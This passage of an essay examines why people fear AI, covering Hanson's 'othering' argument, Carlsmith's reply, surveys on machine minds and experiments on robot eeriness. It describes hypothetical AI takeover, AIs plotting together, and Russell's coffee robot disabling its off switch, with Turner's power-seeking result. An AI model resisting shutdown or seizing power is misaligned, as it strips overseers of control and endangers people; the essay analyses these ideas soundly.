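Hanson also explains his own view this way. He writes that he is on the autistic spectrum, which plausibly makes him more tolerant of unusual styles of thought, and that this "doesn't obviously make me wrong". That seems right, and the same applies to people whose temperament makes them more wary of strange minds.

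### Fear of our own descendants

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson makes a related claim that doesn't depend on evolution. People worry that AIs will be "unaligned", meaning their goals won't match what we want. Hanson replies that our human descendants were never going to be aligned either. He assumes that culture can shape humans in very different ways, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's rate, a decade would bring as much change as five centuries do now. People could then live to see their grandchildren become more powerful than they are, and as foreign to them as Tudor courtiers are to us.

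He then compares this future with the scenario that frightens his readers most, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. He sees three main differences. In the AI scenario, the descendants come from "metal and math" instead of parenting, the change is much faster, and a single AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of the humans it has overtaken. A commenter pointed out that this list doesn't clearly mention the death of all humans, which many people would put first.

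In a note added to his post, Hanson reports that most people who responded to him worried far more about unaligned AI than about unaligned humans. They presumed that such humans would still share much more of what we value, though he complains that they couldn't explain why. Their response suggests that a strange human future frightens people much less than AI does. If AI frightened people mostly by letting them glimpse a strange future, as Hanson argues, a strange human future should frighten them nearly as much. Fear of the future therefore can't account for the extra worry about AI, which must come either from othering or from a belief about how AIs would differ from us.

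Mowshowitz's answers suggest the second. In Lantz's paraphrase, he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC, although they aren't his own. He thinks something about humans has kept most past cultures within a range he can accept, and he doesn't expect AI to stay within it. But he openly defends being partial to humans, so part of Hanson's description fits him, though he denies that it shows a mistake.

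### Carlsmith's reply

Joe Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024) reconstructs Hanson's case. In this version, worried people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and seize property, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks AIs are no more likely than humans to do these things or have such values. If so, the greater fear of AIs is arbitrary. Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the risk seriously, thinks the real disagreement is about whether Hanson's claim about AIs is true.

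Carlsmith first argues that some differences do warrant fear. If Bob likes to murder and you don't, he writes, it makes sense to protect your babies if Bob gains power. Moral rules also depend on differences. Anyone who defends eating apples but not babies, or owning laptops but not slaves, has to say what makes the cases different. So besides showing that people treat AIs as outsiders, Hanson has to show that the difference they have in mind doesn't exist or doesn't matter.

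The leading worriers don't behave as if they were prejudiced against machines, either. Carlsmith says that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others like him don't mind that AIs run on silicon, and are generally happy to care about the welfare of an AI that can feel. Nick Bostrom, whose book did much to spread the fear, co-wrote *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), which considers what society might look like if humans shared it with digital minds, some of which might be sentient or have a claim to political status. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, say AI development should avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. AI safety researchers in Field's survey also largely agreed that AIs may deserve moral concern.

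This counts against a simple dislike of machines, but Hanson could still accuse these people of a subtler prejudice. Many colonial officials sincerely cared about the welfare of the people they ruled but never considered letting them rule themselves. Hanson makes a similar charge in a later post, *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*. He writes that some people think all value would be lost if digital minds developed their own cultures, so they want to keep those minds servile, which looks to him "a lot like slavery". Concern for an AI's suffering doesn't answer that charge. A worried person would have to argue that free AIs would be dangerous or would create a worthless world, and whether that is true again depends on what AIs will be like.

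Hanson expects AIs to behave roughly as humans do, because companies will design them to fit into jobs and social roles that humans now fill, and laws will restrain them as they restrain us. In his April 2023 essay for Quillette, he points out that working adults could band together today, kill all the retirees and take their savings. He thinks the main thing stopping them is fear of punishment and of setting a precedent that someone might later use against them, and that kindness matters less. Hanson thinks that if law can protect retirees from younger and stronger people, it can protect humans from AIs.

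Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument. An AI can fit into the human economy without having human values, just as a con man can be a popular colleague. Threats of punishment also may not work on AIs that hold most of the physical power. Retirees are safe partly because the police, the courts and the army protect them, and because most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

Hanson also relies on companies to monitor and test their AIs closely, because most of the harm from any mistakes falls on them and their customers. The Hugging Face breach makes this less reassuring, since the victim was a company that hadn't built the agents. Hanson did acknowledge that failures could hurt outsiders, and suggested extending liability law to cover them. Lawsuits could help the victims of a break-in, but nobody would be left to sue if AI caused human extinction.

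### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith is more sympathetic to Hanson's claim that human values will drift even without AI. He doubts that the ancient Greeks would be as horrified by us as Hanson supposes. But he asks what would follow if Hanson were right and future humans came to want things that make the world worthless by our standards. People who care about the future would then have a reason to control the values of their human descendants as well as those of AIs. Carlsmith admits that this makes him uncomfortable, and he credits Hanson with noticing the discomfort and its connection to AI.

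Part of the discomfort comes from confusing choosing which mind to create with brainwashing one that already exists. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paper clips. Someone diverts it towards another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. This person hasn't brainwashed Sally, because Sally never existed. In a footnote, though, Carlsmith adds that today's AI training doesn't look like creating a mind from scratch and raises much more serious worries about brainwashing.

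Hanson also argues that we are glad the Greeks didn't manage to fix the future's values to match their own, so perhaps we should let our descendants' values change too. Carlsmith replies that nearly anyone would be glad of whatever process gave them their values, including creatures who loved causing pain. A better question is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad if they understood everything. If Aristotle could be persuaded that slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't easily argue that the Greeks would come to approve, because he thinks reason has had only a modest influence on how values change. He seems to be asking people to accept a future that would horrify them even after careful thought, without explaining why they should.

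Carlsmith concedes that the wish to control what future minds will value is a serious wish for power, and that liberal societies have good reasons to be wary of such wishes. He thinks people who work on AI alignment should take discomfort with this wish seriously. But this concession is about ethics and doesn't make AIs any safer. A person could feel the discomfort strongly and still think that an uncontrolled AI would probably kill everyone.

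### One bloc, or no values at all

Psychologists have found that people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks he missed this part of Hanson's case. Many stories of an AI takeover assume that AIs will act together against humans. Clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they don't see themselves as a side and have little to gain from becoming one. A plot also gets riskier with each new member, since anyone who hears of it may give it away. If AIs have varied goals, an AI plotter would face the same problem, and an AI whose job was to catch others lying would have no special reason to protect the plotters.

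This point favours Hanson, because people who assume without giving a reason that the machines would be united do seem to be thinking in terms of "us" and "them". But there can be good reasons for the assumption. Thousands of copies of one model might cooperate because they share the same goals, without any loyalty to AIs in general. Another commenter replied that even if the AIs were divided, the result could be much the same for humans unless many of them were reliably on our side. History offers some support for this reply. Spain, France and Britain repeatedly fought each other in the Americas, and the people already living there still lost most of their land.

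Hanson assumes that AIs will have values of their own, which humans may dislike because they are unfamiliar. But a reader of his *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* suggested that many worried people imagine something with no values at all, such as grey goo, a hypothetical swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything. Fear of grey goo isn't a prejudice against unfamiliar values, because grey goo has none. The reader also imagines automated factories making self-driving cars in a world without people, and asks whether anyone would think that a good future.

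In Lantz's paraphrase, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a point similar to Hanson's. According to Aaronson, Yudkowsky and his followers say explicitly that they fear being replaced by something trivial that would fill the universe with tiny meaningless shapes, rather than by something different. Aaronson finds it hard to imagine that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be so uninteresting.

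Hanson might answer that people have often denied that outsiders have real thoughts or feelings, as the reader who raised grey goo admits. *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* lists the worry that AIs would feel nothing among the opinions that go with partiality. In Lantz's account, Hanson told the researcher Katja Grace that if customers cared whether their AI cooks and chauffeurs had experiences, they would pay more for ones that did, perhaps at least 5 percent more, and companies would supply them. Grace replied that people might prefer the ones that felt nothing.

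The two objections to Hanson's picture of AI values are that an AI might not feel anything and that it might not pursue anything worth having. These are separate, because a machine could be conscious and still care only about paper clips. To decide whether either doubt is prejudice, we would need to know what AIs are like, and we can't learn that by explaining why people have the doubt.

### Does the correlation show what Hanson thinks it shows?

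Hanson bases his one-factor model on impressions from conversations and gives no measurements. Even if a large survey confirmed the pattern, it wouldn't show that partiality is the cause.

A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that partiality to humans correlates at 0.6 with the belief that AIs will be deceptive and at 0.5 with the belief in a fixed human core. If partiality causes both beliefs and nothing else links them, a simple linear model predicts that the beliefs will correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

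Now suppose that people first believe that AIs will be deceptive, perhaps after reading test results. This makes them side with humans, and siding with humans makes them think that human nature has a reliable core. The correlation between the two beliefs is again 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the other two correlations are also unchanged. A survey taken on a single day would therefore give the same results whether partiality caused the belief about deception or the other way around.

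Hanson partly admits this, writing that causality can go in both directions, from othering to seeing differences and the reverse. Yet he ends the same post by saying that the correlations would be "puzzling and hard to explain" without partiality as a driving force. They wouldn't be very puzzling, because some of these beliefs give people reasons for the others. Anyone who thinks human nature keeps our descendants within bounds, and that AIs have nothing similar to restrain them, has an obvious reason to fear AIs more than descendants.

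Researchers could separate the two explanations by interviewing the same people several times. If partiality comes first, people who already feel strongly on the side of humans should become more suspicious of AI over the following years. If beliefs come first, people should grow more attached to the human side only after hearing something alarming about AI. Experiments would provide stronger evidence. One could show randomly chosen participants credible evidence that an AI system behaves well, then check whether they become less partial to humans. Another could describe the same behaviour to everyone but vary whether a human or a machine was responsible. Researchers have begun to study how people react to machine minds in the laboratory, but they rarely ask participants about extinction.

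Hanson, who has written a book about "ems" (emulations of human brains running on computers), argues that ems would weaken many fears of AI among people who see them as human. Ems are also a useful test case because they are machines with human minds, so they separate being a machine from having an unfamiliar mind. The table shows how fear should vary under each explanation.

| Imagined future mind | If people fear machines as such | If people fear what the mind would do |
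|---|---|---|
| Emulation of a kind person's brain | Afraid | Mostly calm |
| AI that has behaved well in long and difficult tests | Still afraid | Calmer |
| Genetically altered humans who care nothing for us | Mostly calm | Afraid |
| AI whose goals nobody knows | Afraid | Afraid |

Debates about AI risk are nearly always about an AI whose goals nobody knows, and the two explanations make the same prediction in that case. Questions about ems (emulated human minds) and altered humans would help much more in telling the explanations apart.

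Some existing evidence counts weakly against Hanson's view. He says that people who are partial to humans resemble people who are partial to their own race or nation, and he attributes both to a general habit of backing one's own side. If that habit were a major cause of fear of AI, the most group-minded people should be the most afraid. American conservatives usually value loyalty to their own group more than liberals do, but in YouGov's 2026 figures liberals were much more likely to be concerned that AI would end humanity. The evidence is weak because politics also affects these answers in other ways.

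Yudkowsky's own history also fits Hanson's theory poorly. Around 2000 he wanted to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible and expected it to be good for everyone. He became afraid later, when he concluded that intelligence wouldn't automatically bring good values. At least in his case, a belief about AI seems to have changed first and the alarm followed. This is one person's account of his own change of mind, but Hanson's theory is partly about people like him.

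### The opposite diagnosis

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI scientist Yann LeCun also think that fear of AI comes from a mistake about minds, but the mistake they describe is nearly the opposite of the one Hanson describes. They think frightened people imagine that machines are more like us than they are.

Pinker argues in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans have both because we evolved by competing with each other, but a system could be very good at solving problems and have no interest in ruling anyone. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same case in *Scientific American* in 2019. LeCun has also pointed to orangutans, which are highly intelligent but mostly live alone and show little desire to dominate others. On this account, people who expect an intelligent machine to seize power are projecting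 human ambition onto it.

Both diagnoses rely on evolutionary explanations, as does Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017), which attributes the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk to "a form of cognitive bias owed to our evolved psychology". Evolution can apparently explain both why people see machines as too alien and why they see them as too human, so a plausible evolutionary story is weak support for a diagnosis without evidence about what frightened people think.

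People could make both mistakes at once, because they readily imagine machines that scheme but have no sympathy. But Hanson and Pinker give conflicting reasons for expecting AIs to be safe. Hanson's is partly that they will take after us, while Pinker's is that they won't share our drive to dominate. AIs that learn their habits from human writing, as today's language models do, could pick up greed and ambition along with humour and friendship.

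The main reply to Pinker and LeCun draws on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so a machine could seek it without wanting it for its own sake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated this with a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot gets one point for delivering the coffee, and there is a 1 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.99 points if it leaves the switch alone and 1 point if it disables the switch, assuming that disabling it carries no penalty or risk. A robot designed only to maximize its expected score will therefore disable the switch, although it has no survival instinct and no desire to rule anyone.

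LeCun debated this with Russell on Facebook in 2019, arguing that engineers would build safeguards into the robot's goals and would be very stupid not to. In the coffee example, a penalty of more than 0.01 points for touching the switch would be enough. Such a penalty works for a danger the engineers have thought of. Russell's position is that a very capable machine would find ways of protecting its goal that nobody had thought to penalise.

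In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result. In a simplified version, a machine can either be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, the best one will require staying on three times out of four. The theorem shows that in a broad class of simplified environments, most possible goals favour keeping options open. It assumes a machine that always makes the best choice for its goal, which real AI systems don't do, so it doesn't show that they will seek power. It does show that such behaviour wouldn't require a human drive to dominate.

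Pinker and LeCun may therefore be right about some frightened people and wrong about others. Someone who expects machines to resent their makers and take revenge is probably giving them a human motive, but someone who reasons from the coffee robot isn't, even if that reasoning turns out not to apply to real systems. Polls on AI and extinction usually record how worried people are but not why they think an AI would harm anyone, so we can't tell from them how common each kind of fear is.

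## Who believes that machines can have minds, and does that belief go with fear?

Only some fears of AI depend on the machine having a mind. A machine must have feelings to resent its makers, but Russell's coffee robot would disable its off switch without feeling anything. People's beliefs about machine minds might therefore affect how much they fear AI, or which dangers they fear.

People had strong opinions about machine minds when computers could do little besides arithmetic. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing then answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. Two of them rest on beliefs or wishes that people had before they considered any machine.

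### Two objections from 1950

The theological objection is that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but not to animals or machines, so no machine can think. This argument rests almost entirely on a prior worldview, since someone who holds this belief about souls can reach the conclusion without examining a computer.

Turing accepted no part of this argument, but he tried to answer it in theological terms. He thought it limited God's power, because an all-powerful God could give a soul to an elephant, perhaps after improving its brain, and could do the same for a machine. People who built such machines would no more usurp God's power than parents do by having children, and would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates". He added that theological arguments had a poor record, since opponents of Copernicus had once quoted the Bible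 to prove that the sun moves. If his reply is sound, religious belief alone doesn't settle whether machines can think.

Turing called the other objection "heads in the sand". It holds that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they can't. He admitted that people seldom put it so openly, but he thought the feeling affected most people who considered the question. He wrote that humans like to believe they are superior to the rest of creation, and would like it best if they were *necessarily* superior, because then they could never lose their position. He expected the feeling to be strong in intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do, and he suspected that it also explained why the theological argument was popular. He thought consolation was more appropriate than a refutation, and he suggested looking for it in the transmigration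 of souls.

This is an early example of explaining an opinion about AI by the motives of the people who hold it. In Turing's account, sceptics dread the idea of a thinking machine, so they decide that there can't be one. That makes surveys harder to interpret, because someone who had suppressed their fear would tell a pollster that machines have no minds and that AI doesn't worry them, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that disbelief had made them calm.

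Turing also answered the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and that no mechanism could feel grief when its valves fused. Turing replied that, by this standard, nobody can be sure that other people think either, and that we normally follow a "polite convention" that everyone does. Jefferson was asking for experience, the capacity to feel, whereas Turing's game tests only what a machine can do. Other critics listed things they said no machine would ever do, such as fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing thought they were generalising from the clumsy machines they had seen, much as English children conclude that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. A belief formed this way should change when people meet better machines, but a belief about souls might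 not.

### What researchers and the public expect

Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This happened a little later than he predicted. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers who had published at leading venues (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Fifty-nine percent of the public thought that AI systems more likely than not already had intelligence, defined as the capacity to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, compared with 40 percent of the researchers.

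The main questions were about *subjective experience*, which the survey defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain. A thermostat responds to cold but presumably feels nothing, so it has no subjective experience. All participants estimated the chance that an AI system with subjective experience would never exist, and some also estimated the chance that one would exist by certain dates. The table gives the median answers.

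| An AI system with subjective experience will exist | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The two groups are surprisingly close, except that the public is more likely to say never. Respondents disagreed more than the medians show. Researchers' median estimate for 2024 was 1 percent, but their mean was 12 percent, because a minority thought it quite likely that such a system already existed. The researchers who took part may also be unrepresentative, since they were only 6.2 percent of those who received the invitation. But the invitation mentioned only AI, not consciousness, so an interest in machine minds shouldn't have drawn them in.

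People were much more likely to expect machines to have agency than feelings. Asked when AI would probably acquire various capacities, 27 percent of the public said it would never have motives and act on them, and 52 percent said it would never have emotions. Among researchers, the figures were 6 and 26 percent. So at least about a quarter of the public must expect machines to act on their own motives but never have emotions, and evidently still draw Jefferson's distinction.

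### What religion predicts

Dreksler and colleagues found no sign that religious people expect conscious machines later than other people, or not at all, as the theological objection suggests they would. They tested whether age, gender, politics, religiosity or use of generative AI predicted the year in which a person thought the chance of AI subjective experience would reach 50 percent. None of these predicted the public's answers, and only AI use predicted the researchers'. Researchers who used generative AI more than once a day gave a median year of 2043, compared with 2088 for the few who had tried it once or twice and stopped.

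This test could easily have missed the people Turing had in mind. About half of the participants got a version of the question that required a year and didn't allow "never", so someone who believes God gives souls only to humans couldn't answer honestly. A better test would have checked whether religiosity predicted the separate estimate that AI will never have experiences, but the published regressions don't include it.

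Religiosity did predict what people wanted governments to do, but in opposite directions among researchers and the public. Researchers who were more religious were more likely to agree that governments should encourage the development of AI systems with subjective experience. Members of the public who were more religious were more likely to want regulation now and to support a ban. Perhaps the religious researchers saw themselves as building what Turing called mansions for the souls God creates, while other believers thought the same project irreverent. But the survey didn't ask for reasons, and the researchers differ from the public in many other ways, including nationality and occupation, that could explain the contrast.

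The contrast may also be due to chance. Participants responded to 14 statements about developers, governments, risks and benefits, and the analysis tested five personal traits against each one, making 70 tests per group. Even if none of these traits mattered, we would expect three or four tests per group to look significant at the usual 5 percent level. Dreksler and colleagues did not correct for this and describe the results as exploratory. The safest conclusion is that religious belief doesn't produce a single attitude to machine minds, which is roughly what Turing's reply would suggest.

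On one survey item, 59 percent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14 percent disagreed. Among researchers, 46 percent agreed and 25 percent disagreed. People can agree with this statement without believing that AI can have subjective experience, so these results don't show whether those who do believe it are more afraid of AI.

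### A ban on sentient machines

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies which beings people care about morally, has been asking Americans about sentient AI since 2021. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) reported results from 3,500 participants in 2021 and 2023, and were surprised by how much mind people perceived in AI. *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the same surveys, reports that perceived mind, moral concern for AIs and expectations of harm all rose between those years. Seeing a mind in AI may make people expect harm from it, but ChatGPT also came out between the two years and could have raised all three separately, by talking like a person and by making AI seem powerful.

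*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) describes a survey wave from November and December 2024 with a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults. Seventeen percent said that sentient robots or AIs already existed, 45 percent said they didn't, and 38 percent weren't sure. Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58 percent in 2021 to 62 percent in 2023 and 66 percent in 2024.

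The 66 percent figure is much higher than the one from the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, in which only 31 percent of the public agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience. Part of the difference comes from recruitment. Dreksler's team recruited the public through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. Pauketat and her colleagues also gave their own survey to 1,510 Prolific users, and support for a ban in that group was 57 percent, so recruitment accounts for about nine of the 35 points. Most of the rest probably comes from wording and counting. The Sentience Institute leaves out people with no opinion when it calculates agreement, while Dreksler's percentages include people who chose a neutral answer. "Sentience" may also sound more alarming than "subjective experience". Because of these differences, neither figure reliably measures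 how many Americans fear conscious machines.

In the 2024 wave, the nationally representative sample perceived more mind in AI than the Prolific sample did, with average scores of 45.6 and 40.6, and also more threat, with averages of 4.7 and 4.5. This doesn't show that people who see more mind in AI feel more threatened by it, because a pattern between groups need not hold among the individuals in them.

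Pauketat and colleagues also estimated how far familiarity with AI explained the gaps between their samples. Their estimates suggest that people who read and watched more about AI tended to perceive more mind in it but less threat. People with more varied personal experience of AI, such as having talked with one or discussed it with friends, seem to have perceived slightly more mind and more threat. If perceived mind and threat reflected a single attitude, they should have risen or fallen together in both cases. The estimates are rough, and factors outside the model explained most of the gaps, but they don't support a simple rule that seeing a mind in AI makes people afraid.

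### Does ChatGPT have experiences?

In a study published in 2024 by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, 300 American adults rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience on a scale from 1 (clearly none) to 100 (clearly some). One third chose 1. The other two thirds saw at least some possibility that it was conscious, which led to headlines such as Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. People who used such tools more often tended to give higher ratings.

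Colombatto and Fleming repeated the question about a year later with the philosopher Jonathan Birch. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 43 percent of 410 participants chose the lowest point on the scale, so the share who saw some possibility of consciousness had fallen from 67 to 57 percent. Participants in the second study also did another task, but those who did it first gave slightly higher ratings, so the task probably doesn't explain the fall. Use of chatbots spread quickly between the two studies, so if using ChatGPT were enough to convince people that it was conscious, we would expect the share to have risen. People who are inclined to see a mind in ChatGPT may enjoy using it more.

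The headlines also made the belief sound firmer than it was. The median rating in the second study was 6 out of 100, which means little more than not ruling the possibility out. That is consistent with the 5 percent chance that the typical member of the public in Dreksler's study gave to conscious AI in 2024. On average, participants rated ChatGPT at 59 for traits related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, but only 12 for traits related to experience, such as fear and hope.

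The 2025 study then tested whether these beliefs affected behaviour. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right only about 62 percent of the time, so all participants got advice of about the same quality. When it contradicted them, they switched 58 percent of the time.

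People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent followed its advice much more often, while those who thought it more capable of feeling followed it slightly less. For consciousness, the correlation with taking advice was −0.10, so differences in belief accounted for only about 1 percent of the differences in behaviour. Colombatto and colleagues found strong evidence against a positive correlation and no clear evidence for a negative one. Yet people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, even though they didn't follow its advice more often during the task.

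Someone can trust a chatbot's answers about geography and still fear it, just as a householder can trust a locksmith's skill and still not want him to keep a key. The study does show that attributing a mind to AI involves more than one attitude, because believing that it can think and believing that it can feel were related differently to the same behaviour. However, the correlations can't show whether the beliefs or the behaviour came first. Somebody who finds chatbots unsettling may be both reluctant to take their advice and readier to imagine that something is going on inside them.

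### Making a machine seem to feel

Experimenters can get around this problem by varying how much mind a machine seems to have and measuring people's reactions. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner did this in three experiments published in 2012. In the first, viewers saw a video of a robot's head, filmed either from the front, showing a humanlike face, or from behind, showing its wiring. The face made the robot seem more capable of feeling and more unnerving, and the impression that it could feel helped to explain the unease.

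A face changes many things besides perceived feelings, so the second experiment didn't use one. Each participant read about a supercomputer that was either an ordinary machine, able to plan and act by itself, or able to feel. The computer that could feel was the most unnerving, although it looked like any other computer. The third experiment described a man instead, and participants found him most unnerving when he lacked the capacity to feel. This suggests that participants were disturbed by the mismatch with what they expected, which was for humans to have feelings and machines not to. In 2020, Markus Appel and colleagues similarly found that humanoid robots described in writing as able to feel seemed eerier than those described as able to plan or as mere tools.

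In these experiments, people found a machine with feelings more unnerving than one without. That fits poorly with the simplest version of the othering explanation, in which people fear machines because machines are so unlike us. If that were the reason, a machine with feelings should be less frightening, since it has more in common with us.

Francesca Ferrari, Maria Paola Paladino and Jolanda Jetten offered a reason for this in 2016. Older research had found that groups can feel threatened when another group becomes too similar to them. For example, a Canadian who has nothing against Americans may still dislike being mistaken for one. Ferrari and her colleagues thought that humans might feel the same way about robots. In two studies, they showed people pictures of mechanical robots, humanoid robots with a roughly human shape, and androids that looked like exact copies of people. Androids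 caused the most concern about damage to humans and human identity, followed by humanoids and then mechanical robots. In the second study, participants also thought that androids blurred the distinction between humans and robots the most, and this accounted for their greater concern.

Ferrari's team also measured how much mind people attributed to the robots. In the first study, the robots' appearance explained the concern, but attributed mind didn't. Gray and Wegner found that perceived feelings mattered, but they asked how creepy a machine was, while Ferrari's team asked what harm it might do to humans as a group. The findings may not conflict, since a machine could easily be creepy without threatening anybody's identity.

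Agency alone can also cause alarm. In 2017, Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler had 92 people watch two virtual characters hold an emotional conversation. Everybody saw the same scene, but some were told that humans controlled the characters and others that computers did, either by following a script or by acting autonomously. The people who were told that autonomous computers controlled the characters found them eeriest. In the same year, Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck showed people videos of robots. Those who saw robots that could disregard human commands considered robots a greater threat to human jobs, safety and identity, and were more opposed to robotics research, than those who saw robots that couldn't.

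The second result is hard to call a prejudice, because a robot that can ignore an order to stop is more dangerous, other things being equal, than one that can't. A computer that feels hungry doesn't make anyone physically less safe. Reactions to machines that feel therefore look more like a response to strangeness, while reactions to autonomous machines may include a sensible judgement about risk.

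All these experiments measured reactions to brief descriptions, pictures or scenes, and none of them asked about human extinction. It is also uncertain how far the findings about robots apply to language models, which have no face or body. In a conversation, the way the model talks seems to matter most. *AI models as consciousness attributors* cites a survey in which self-reflection and expressions of emotion made a language model seem conscious more than apparent knowledge did. But the same remark made the model seem more conscious to some participants and less conscious to others. If a chatbot says it is sad, one user may think it is in distress, while another may take the remark as a sales tactic.

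Language models may also change which qualities people consider uniquely human. *The Embodied Hijack* mentions research in which exposure to such models had this effect. In 2023, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that people who had learned about advances in AI gave more weight to distinctively human attributes when judging what was essential to being human. This resembles the feeling behind Turing's "heads in the sand" objection. If machines take over one kind of thinking, people can keep their special position by deciding that some other quality matters more.

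### More fear, less fear or a different fear

Seeing more mind in AI seems to change what people feel about it more reliably than it changes how much they fear it. Gray and Wegner's experiments show that machines that appear to have feelings can make people uneasy, but unease in a laboratory may not last. In the 2024 study, frequent users of ChatGPT attributed more consciousness to it. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, members of the public who used generative AI more often were less likely to think that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous. They were more likely to think that it would behave morally and to support protecting its welfare. Using AI may have calmed these people, or people who were never afraid may use it more. But Pauketat and colleagues measured perceived mind and perceived threat in the same people, and their figures suggest that personal experience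 of AI was associated with seeing slightly more mind in it and also more threat.

Believing that a machine can feel can also make a person afraid *for* it. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that its conversational system LaMDA was sentient. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* traces his belief to the system's apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. Lemoine argued that Google should ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. He believed LaMDA had far more of a mind than his colleagues did, and his main concern was for its rights.

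Fear of extinction doesn't seem to require a belief that any existing machine is sentient. Around the time 17 percent of Americans told the Sentience Institute that sentient AI existed, another poll found that 36 percent were concerned that AI would end the human race. Even if everyone in the first group shared that concern, more than half of the concerned would not have thought that sentient AI existed yet. Some may have expected it soon, since the median American in the 2023 survey thought it was five years away. Others may have been worried about agency alone. The coffee robot argument requires a machine that can plan and pursue its goal well, and the public already rates AI fairly high on planning. Someone who agrees with Jefferson that no mechanism will ever feel grief could be more frightened for that reason, because a machine without feelings would also have no pity.

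## Which prior beliefs predict worry about AI?

According to the worldview explanation, people's existing opinions about business, government, equality and new technology determine how they react to AI. Nearly everyone has such opinions, but few people have a settled theory of machine minds. If the explanation is right, we should be able to guess how much AI worries a stranger from how they voted and what they think of free markets, without asking what they have read or seen about AI.

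### Two paragraphs about nanotechnology

*Cultural cognition* is the tendency to judge how dangerous something is by the values of the groups one belongs to. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) give a psychological reason for it in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*. People find it easier to believe that what they admire is good for society and what they despise is dangerous than to believe the opposite. For example, two neighbours might hear that a factory is poisoning the river, though neither has tested the water. The one who admires enterprise is reluctant to believe it, while the one who thinks factory owners are greedy believes it at once.

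Kahan's team measures values on two scales. One runs from individualists, who think people should look after themselves without help or interference, to communitarians, who put the group first. The other runs from hierarchs, who are comfortable with firm differences of rank, to egalitarians, who want to reduce them. The theory predicts that individualists and hierarchs will play down the risks of new technology, because acknowledging those risks would justify restraining markets and challenge people in authority. It predicts that egalitarians and communitarians will take the risks more seriously, because they already distrust commerce and industry.

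To test this, the researchers chose a technology that people hadn't made up their minds about: nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. In December 2006, they surveyed about 1,850 Americans online, more than half of whom had never heard of it. About 1,500 participants read a short neutral description and then said, on a four-point scale, whether the risks outweighed the benefits or vice versa. The other 350 or so also read two more paragraphs before answering, one listing possible benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and new treatments for disease, and one listing possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. If balanced information simply educates people, the views of those who read it should have ended up closer together, or at least shifted in the same direction.

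People who received the information gave almost the same average answer as those who didn't (2.65 and 2.66, where a higher number means a more favourable view). But the cultural groups, which barely differed without the information, diverged with it. Individualists averaged 2.62 without it and 2.73 with it, while communitarians averaged 2.70 and 2.54. Hierarchs and egalitarians diverged in the same way, though by less.

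*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, published in *Nature Nanotechnology*, describes its evidence as strong. The pattern matches the prediction, but the shifts are small. The largest was 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and the divergence between hierarchs and egalitarians passed only a lenient statistical test. Kahan and colleagues expect more polarisation outside the laboratory, where people choose news sources that suit them. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

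### Values and opinions of AI

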